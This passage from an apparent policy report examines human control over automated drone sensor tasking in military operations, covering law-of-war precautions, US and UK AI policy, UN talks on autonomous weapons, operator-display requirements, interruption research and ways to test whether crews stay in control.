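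The protocol also requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In 2023, the US Defense Department's law of war manual adopted a similar requirement that decision-makers presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A crew that sees no weapons should therefore not treat that as evidence that weapons are hidden.

Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Someone must therefore keep looking for civilians until the attack can no longer be stopped, which is difficult if every camera is fixed on the aiming point.

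The inspector general found no violation of the law in the Kabul case. Legality depends on the information reasonably available to people at the time, so this finding does not show that the surveillance was good. Holder argues that governments should treat the law as a minimum, since an attack can be lawful and still kill civilians. Holder also recommends releasing transcripts, video and cockpit recordings so that outsiders can examine how forces reach these decisions. The public cannot do that for Kabul because the full report is classified.

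Holder's warning about rules becoming a checklist is persuasive, but the Uruzgan case also gives a reason to value legal advice. While the rules led some people to look for justification for a strike, the lawyer at Kandahar applied them by looking for what was missing, and he concluded that the evidence was too weak.

### Policies on autonomy and AI

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not generally cover sensor tasking. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. But it explicitly excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

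The boundary is less clear for armed drones. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that use autonomy to find, track and identify potential targets, or to point them out to an operator. The directive can therefore cover software that does this as part of a weapon system. It would not normally cover the same software on an unarmed drone, even if another aircraft attacked what the drone had found. The attacking forces would still have to follow the law of armed conflict.

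The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a directive issued in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, not just in weapons. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive would cover AI software that controls where an unarmed drone points its sensors.

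For such software, the principle of understanding should mean that staff know which priorities it follows and where it is likely to fail. Bias and harm mitigation should include checking whether it repeatedly ignores some places or misses civilians. However, the directive is internal policy, and its principles do not specify how much drone time a collection manager should keep for general search.

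Governments meeting in Geneva on 21 November agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*The Science Diplomat*, November 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In an earlier statement quoted by Holder, Russia argued that existing law applies fully to these weapons and needs no adaptation.

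The agreement to draft rules does not settle whether they will cover sensor tasking. In working drafts from 2024 and 2025, the expert group described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. An unarmed drone that only sends pictures to a person would not fit that description.

### Does human control have to reach the sensors?

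Article 36, the group that published Holder's study, helped to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Most supporters agree that a person must do more than press a button when a machine prompts them to. They disagree about how early in the process that control should begin.

The narrow view is that a person should decide whether, when and against what to use a weapon. This gives negotiators a clear boundary between cameras and weapons that can kill people. The same video may help troops navigate, find a missing soldier or choose a target, and a drone's crew may not know at takeoff which of these the video will be used for. People could not control every camera movement across thousands of drones, and governments would probably resist rules that restricted so much of their intelligence work.

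On a wider view, a person cannot exercise much control over an attack without controlling, or at least understanding, how the information was collected. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues that military control is spread across the whole targeting process, so looking only at the final decision misses much of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions should be traceable to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. By that standard, software that keeps cameras on an old target after the commander's reasons have changed is not fully under human control, even if a person later approves the strike.

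The Uruzgan case is a strong example in support of the wider view. The ground commander had the authority to attack or wait, but this did not give him control over the information he received, and he decided without knowing that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving.

Both cases are also evidence against a simple version of the wider view, because people were already controlling the sensors. Crews pointed the cameras, analysts watched the video, and commanders decided what it meant. Requiring a person to approve each camera movement would have changed little in either case.

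A more useful rule would require the person authorising an attack to know what the sensors and software were set to detect, which areas they had not covered, and whether anyone watching disagreed with the conclusion. In Uruzgan, such a rule would have meant telling the ground commander about the screeners' warning. It would have helped less in Kabul, where the strike team had not recognised the child in its own video.

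## What must a system provide to keep people in charge of its attention?

A crew can tell its commander what the sensors have missed only if the control station shows it. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 unmanned-systems experts and found that in 2012 many stations gave a poor picture of even one aircraft. Operators wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers because the displays did little to show gradual changes, and one pilot trainer felt that 90 percent of the training went on workarounds. Cook and Smallman also asked how people and automation should share the work in about twenty years, and what people would need to know under that arrangement.

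### What the experts would hand over

Cook and Smallman arranged the work in a matrix. The rows were the roles of vehicle operator, sensor operator and mission commander, and the columns were the tasks of monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. A sensor operator, for example, monitors the camera, detects a drop in image quality, assesses whether the problem is worth fixing, and decides whether to fly differently or switch to another sensor.

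Six experts checked the matrix. Thirteen others, all from a company that supplies unmanned aircraft, then took coloured highlighters and marked how people and automation shared each task at the time, and how they should share it in future. They used a five-step scale, which the researchers explained with the example of abnormal readings from a vehicle:

| Step | Who deals with abnormal readings |
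|---|---|
| Fully human | The operator watches the readings and finds every problem. |
| Human delegated | Software reports every abnormal reading, and the operator decides which ones matter. |
| Human supervised | Software reports a selection, and the operator approves or dismisses each report. |
| Nearly autonomous | Software decides which readings matter, and the operator has a limited time to dismiss its reports. |
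| Fully autonomous | Software decides which readings matter, and the operator cannot review or dismiss them. |

"Human supervised" resembles management by consent, and "nearly autonomous" resembles management by exception. In choosing, the experts considered whether a task needed long experience, whether its rules depended on the context, whether it involved many things at once, and how serious a failure would be.

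They marked nearly all existing work as fully human, including every task of the mission commander. The few exceptions included stabilising the camera and running its scanning pattern, which were already automatic. For the future, they wanted automation to do much more of the detecting and assessing for vehicle and sensor operators. They wanted people to stay more involved in choosing a course of action and in much of the mission commander's work, such as noticing events that would dissatisfy whoever had asked for the information. The more critical the event, the more they wanted a person to approve the response.

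For the drones at the river, this would mean software could detect that the picture of the bridge had blurred and calculate whether another pass would help, while a person would decide whether the bridge still justified using a drone.

The experts' preference for human decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers told them before they marked anything that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people rather than replace them. The researchers also encouraged them to assign tasks with serious consequences to people. Cook and Smallman acknowledge that current operators have little experience of relying on automation, so their answers show what they would accept more than what would work best.

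In the last set of interviews, eight trainers from a US Air Force school reviewed what a system that detects problems should report. They wanted to see the type of problem and its severity immediately, but were willing to look up details such as exactly how long it would last. An alert on the MQ-9 Reaper shows why the type matters. It warned that the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. The aircraft could be about to correct itself, or the pilot could have left a speed lever in the wrong position, and the pilot had to search other displays to find out which. An alert that a drone has left the bridge would be just as ambiguous unless it showed whether the operator, the planner or a lost link was responsible.

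A later American project, Smart Sensor, examined similar questions for an AI "brain" meant to fit any unmanned aircraft. While developing the display, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab and its partners met four groups of pilots, sensor operators, analysts and other users, with 17, 11, 22 and 33 people. They learned which tasks users preferred to keep manual, but their 2022 public summary does not list those tasks. They also proposed showing a competence score alongside the usual confidence score, to indicate how well the software's training had prepared it for the task. A detector trained on tanks might label a lorry as a tank with high confidence, and an analyst who saw a low competence score would know to check.

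### Eight requirements

The requirements below rest on different kinds of evidence. "Experiment" means researchers tested something close to the requirement with operators. "Expert opinion" covers interviews, doctrine and designers' analyses of the work. "Reasoning alone" means the argument has not been tested directly.

Much of the expert opinion comes from two design studies. *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions* (Massie, Nehme and Cummings, 2007) analysed a mission in which an operator on a ship supervises unmanned vehicles that search a bay for mines and threats before special forces land. It mapped the operator's tasks and decisions and derived 135 pieces of information that the display should provide. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) drew on work with firefighters and other users to describe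 how people should direct a group of rescue drones. Neither study measured whether operators did better with the resulting design.

1. *The display shows the current priorities, who set each one and when it expires.* (Expert opinion, but reasoning alone for the expiry.) Operators cannot easily question a priority if they do not know whose it is. Massie and colleagues wanted operators returning from an interruption to see which orders had changed and when. An expiry time would prompt someone to cancel the watch on the ford after the battalion had crossed. Because operations often run late, the software should ask the requester before the priority expires instead of silently dropping it. To test this, a trainer can leave an outdated priority in the list and measure how long the operator takes to question it.

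2. *Before a change, the display shows what it would gain and what would go unwatched.* (Expert opinion.) A tiny change in a weight can move a whole drone while hardly affecting the planner's score. In the process that Massie and colleagues describe, an operator who needs another vehicle gets a list of suitable ones. The operator looks first for vehicles with the most time to spare, then for those doing work of similar or lower priority. A test could offer two changes with equal gains, only one of which uncovers something important, and compare people's choices with and without the preview.

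3. *The operator can adjust several goals at once.* (Experiment, with weak results.) Orders often include second and third priorities, which a control with one setting cannot express. In the MIT experiment by Clare and colleagues, people who could combine goals felt more capable and seemed more aware, but their missions did not go measurably better. To test this, operators could receive orders with ranked goals, and the commander could judge whether the sensors followed the ranking.

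4. *People can set limits that the planner cannot cross.* (Expert opinion.) In a weighted sum, a large enough weight on one goal can outweigh everything else, so protection for troops under fire should not depend on a weight. Agrawal and colleagues give each drone a set of permissions, which its software checks before acting and which people can change during the mission. For example, an operator might withdraw a drone's permission to track people without approval in weather for which its vision software has had no training. Limits can also conflict, since three drones cannot keep a constant watch on four distant places. The software should then show which limits conflict instead of ignoring one. Engineers can test the limits by raising one weight as far as it will go and checking that every limit still holds.

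5. *The operator receives notice of every change the machine makes.* (Experiment, though on other kinds of change.) Someone who did not choose a change may not know that it has happened. Experiments with eye tracking show that notices can help people spot new objects and altered readings, but those experiments did not test changes of priority. Agrawal and colleagues add that the software should record a reason for each decision that it can later explain to a person. Most changes need only an entry in a list, while the loss of a view that somebody relies on may justify an interruption. A test could have the software move a drone while the operator is busy, then measure how long the operator takes to say what moved and why.

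6. *The operator can reverse a change with one action.* (Reasoning alone.) The button restores the old priorities immediately, but not the old view. If a drone has flown away from the bridge for two minutes, it needs about two more to get back, so the gap in coverage is twice as long as the delay in reversing the change. The button should undo only the chosen change, because undoing everything since then could erase a newer order. A test should time how long it takes for the camera to see the bridge again, as well as how long the operator takes to press the button.

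7. *The display states what each drone will do if its link fails.* (Expert opinion.) Massie and colleagues wanted operators to see a vehicle's pre-set emergency action and how it would affect other vehicles. The right action can change during a mission. Agrawal and colleagues describe an example from discussions with the Navy in which a drone that finds someone overboard, with no other help nearby, does not fly home when its battery runs low. It lands on the water and acts as a beacon, unless a person restores the usual return. A drone watching the bridge needs an equally clear rule about whether to stay there, go home or take up another task. A tester can cut the link without warning, ask the operator what the drone is doing, and compare the answer with its recorded track.

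8. *A log records who changed what, when and why.* (Expert opinion.) British doctrine already tells staff to record decisions to redirect a sensor. A useful log would also include the software's own changes, the proposals that people refused and those that nobody answered, because an unanswered proposal may explain why a drone stayed where it was. The Smart Sensor team gives users different powers according to their roles, which helps only if crew members do not share logins. To test the log, someone who missed the mission could use it to explain why a bridge went unwatched.

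A screen showing all of this at once would be very hard to read. Massie and colleagues sorted their 135 items into 15 groups and found that the operator needed only seven throughout the mission. The others could appear when the operator started a particular task or an alarm sounded. The priorities and the places without coverage should always be on display, because an operator may have no prompt to look for them.

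### When to interrupt an operator

Notices can distract operators as well as inform them. In *Maschinelle Abschätzung von Situationsbewusstsein zur Umsetzung eines adaptiven Assistenzsystems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, Schwerd (2023) tested an assistant designed to interrupt only when necessary. The assistant tracked people's eyes and their use of the controls in a simulated fighter cockpit, compared what they had apparently seen with the current situation, and notified them of what they had missed.

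Ten people with very different amounts of flying experience tried the assistant in two missions. In one, they sent drones to inspect or attack objects that appeared on a map. If someone seemed not to have noticed a new object after five seconds, the assistant drew a coloured circle around it. If the object was outside the visible part of the map, a flashing arrow pointed towards it.

People noticed new objects sooner with the assistant, but they did not reliably act faster. The average time to notice an object fell from 27 to 19 seconds, and very long delays became less common. The median time to assign a drone fell only from 49 to 46 seconds, which was not statistically significant. One person became much faster at assigning drones and another much slower.

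In the other mission, people followed instructions while flying through gusts of wind. The assistant gave spoken notices about altitude, speed, the route, warnings and new messages. People kept significantly closer to the correct speed with the assistant than without it. They also kept closer to the correct altitude but followed the route less closely, though neither of these changes was significant. Schwerd suggests that the notices about speed and altitude distracted people from the route, or that people stopped heeding route warnings after some false ones.

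Everyone flew without the assistant first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also compared the assistant with no help. Schwerd expects that an ordinary alarm for actual errors would have produced much better results. However, designing one requires knowing exactly what the operator is trying to achieve, which is difficult when the commander's needs keep changing.

After the flying mission, nine of the ten people believed the assistant had improved their performance, and seven found it useful. Some lost trust in it because it interrupted them when they had made no mistake. One person stopped checking the message display and relied on the assistant to announce anything new. A fighter pilot did the same in a later test, which Schwerd sees as a possible sign of cooperation between pilot and machine. This reliance is also a risk for sensor prioritisation, because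 the assistant may fail to announce a message containing the commander's new question.

The later test involved three fighter pilots, who also directed drones in more realistic missions. Schwerd had revised the assistant so that many of its notices appeared only when a reading or threat met a set condition. One pilot had zoomed in on a small part of the map to identify an air defence site when another site appeared outside that area and threatened one of the drones. A notice alerted the pilot, who responded immediately.

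The notices got in the way when the pilots were busiest. At one point, two air defence sites had become active, an enemy aircraft had entered the area, and one of the drones was under fire. The pilot concentrated on saving the drone and ignored everything else. The assistant could not distinguish a sensible decision to ignore something from a failure to notice it, so it put up more notices until four were on the map at once.

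Other notices told pilots what they already knew. Some pilots who were deliberately climbing or descending heard spoken altitude reports that were already out of date. One pilot got a notice about speed while watching a timing display that depended on speed. Eye tracking shows where people look, but not what they understand or expect. On crowded maps, it could also prevent needed notices because it counted everything close to the point of gaze as seen. An operator looking at a parked vehicle could therefore get no notice about an unseen convoy beside it.

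The pilots preferred notices on the map to spoken ones, which interrupted them wherever they were looking. But the map notices were mostly about threats and targets, while the spoken ones were mostly about routine flight data, so content may explain the preference as much as form does. One pilot also objected that notices of new threats and new ground targets had the same design.

These results support interrupting an operator immediately only if the information could change a decision before they would otherwise see it, they have probably not noticed it, and they could not easily have predicted it. Everything else can go on the map or wait until the operator finishes the current job. Schwerd suggests delaying notices until then, but the software would have to recognise when a job had ended.

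Massie and colleagues' simpler solution is to let the operator postpone an alarm. Every screen then shows that the alarm is waiting and for how long. Once the operator has dealt with the interruption, the display shows how long it lasted, which orders changed, and what the vehicles collected or missed in the meantime.

At the river, a report of engines to the east would justify interrupting the operator, but another parked vehicle near the ford would not. A new question from the commander would nearly always justify it, because the operator cannot predict the question and the drones may be watching the wrong place until someone acts on it. Even then, notice of the question might have to wait a few seconds if the operator was steering a drone away from enemy fire.

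### From the commander's question to a new view

If the system met all eight requirements, the change of plan at the river could go as follows. The times are invented, but the convoy still needs 16 minutes to reach the river, so it would arrive at 03:56.

1. *03:40.* The patrol reports engines, and the commander types, "Can their reserves reach the river before we do?" Software drafts a requirement to find vehicles of any kind on the eastern road and report their number, direction and speed by 03:50. The commander sees the draft beside the original question and can correct or cancel it. If the draft mentioned only armoured vehicles, this would be the easiest point to catch the mistake.

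2. *03:41.* The collection operations manager sees the requirement in the list of priorities, with the commander's name and its expiry time. The manager can change its rank, refuse it, or refer a conflict to a superior. An existing limit requires one drone to stay at the ford, so the planner can use only the two drones at the bridges.

3. *03:42.* The planner proposes sending the drone from the northern bridge. The preview shows that the flight will take four minutes, that the drone has a 70 percent chance of answering the question, and that a company commander is relying on its view of the bridge. The operator can approve the move, choose the other bridge's drone, or refuse. The same approval tells the detection software to look for every type of vehicle and puts moving vehicles on the road at the top of the alerts.

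4. *A few seconds later.* The operator approves. The company commander receives a message that the northern bridge is unwatched and can object to the manager. Until the drone confirms that it has received the order, the display shows the order as sent but unconfirmed. If the link fails before the order arrives, the drone stays at the bridge, as its stated default requires, and the operator can choose another drone.

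5. *03:46.* The camera reaches the road. The operator can turn it, zoom out or recall the drone. Software reports ten lorries, along with a low competence score because it has had little training on lorries at night. An analyst examines the picture and can confirm, correct or reject the report.

6. *03:47.* The commander learns that ten lorries are 4.5 kilometres from the river, about nine minutes away, and that no camera has watched the northern bridge since 03:42. The commander can keep the drone with the convoy, send it back or ask a new question.

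7. *03:50.* The requirement is about to expire, so the software asks the commander whether to extend it. The log contains the original question, every version of the requirement, each approval and the times when the bridge was unwatched.

The later the operator stops the change, the more coverage is lost. Refusing the change before it is approved loses almost none. If the operator recalls the drone when it reaches the road at 03:46, it cannot return to the bridge until 03:50, leaving a gap of about eight minutes in coverage of the bridge. The preview is therefore more valuable than the button that reverses the change, but the button is still necessary because people will sometimes approve a mistake.

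Each check also takes time. Here the commander, manager and operator take about two minutes in total, which leaves nine minutes to act on the answer. If one of them took five minutes longer, only four would remain. The software can save time by preparing the preview while the manager considers the rank, but it should not move the drone until both people have approved.

The third step prevents the original failure at the river, where the camera moved but the detection settings and alert order stayed the same. Without a single approval for all three, someone has to remember to change each one separately, probably at the busiest moment of the night.

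### How to test for control

A test of human control has to count the wrong recommendations that people stop separately from the right ones that they refuse, because a good mission score does not prove that people are in control. Suppose software makes 20 recommendations, of which 18 are right. One operator accepts all of them and is right 18 times. Another refuses both wrong recommendations but also two right ones, and is right 18 times too. Only the second operator stopped any of the software's mistakes.

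The wrong recommendations should include different kinds of mistake. The software might misidentify a tractor as a military lorry, or it might identify everything correctly but follow the commander's old priorities. The second mistake is a better test of control because the pictures will look convincing and the software's confidence may be high, so an operator can catch it only by knowing what the commander now wants.

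Two wrong recommendations are too few to judge one operator, but adding many more could make operators suspicious of everything the software proposes. Testers can instead combine the results of 20 operators who each face two. Even if they stop all 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent (at 95 percent confidence, treating the 40 cases as independent). That rate might be acceptable for routine reconnaissance but not for watching troops under fire.

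Testers should include unannounced changes of priority to see whether the operator notices that the commander's needs have changed. The commander might mention the reserves in a chat message without giving a formal order, or a report might make the original question irrelevant. Testers should measure how long the crew takes to raise the matter with the commander and how long it takes to redirect the sensors. They should also include messages that sound urgent but don't change the priorities, because otherwise an operator who moves a drone after every message would appear highly alert.

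The test should involve the whole crew, including the person who sets the priorities and the analysts. Testing a single operator in a laboratory could show that the operator points the camera correctly, but not that a new order had failed to reach the people examining the pictures. Some of the changes should come after two or three hours, when attention has had time to drift.

Testers should sometimes cut the link just after the operator has sent an order, when the plan on the screen may differ from the drone's actual task. The operator should be able to say whether the drone received the order, what it is doing now, and when the crew will next hear from it. When the link returns, the crew should check whether the drone's orders are still valid before the drone acts on anything queued.

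The most direct test is to hide the screens at an unpredictable moment and ask which places no sensor is watching. At the river, three drones leave four of the seven places unwatched. Someone who picked four places at random would get 2.3 right on average, so naming two or three correctly is not evidence of awareness. The testers should also ask how long each place has been unwatched and who was relying on coverage of it, since a road unwatched for two minutes is a different problem from one unwatched all night.

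Operators who expect these questions may memorise the gaps, which would make the system look better than it is in normal use. Asking only once or twice per mission reduces that effect. Testers can then repeat the missions with one feature removed, such as the preview or the list of unwatched places, using different crews so that practice does not distort the comparison. If operators do just as well without a feature, it may not be worth the screen space.
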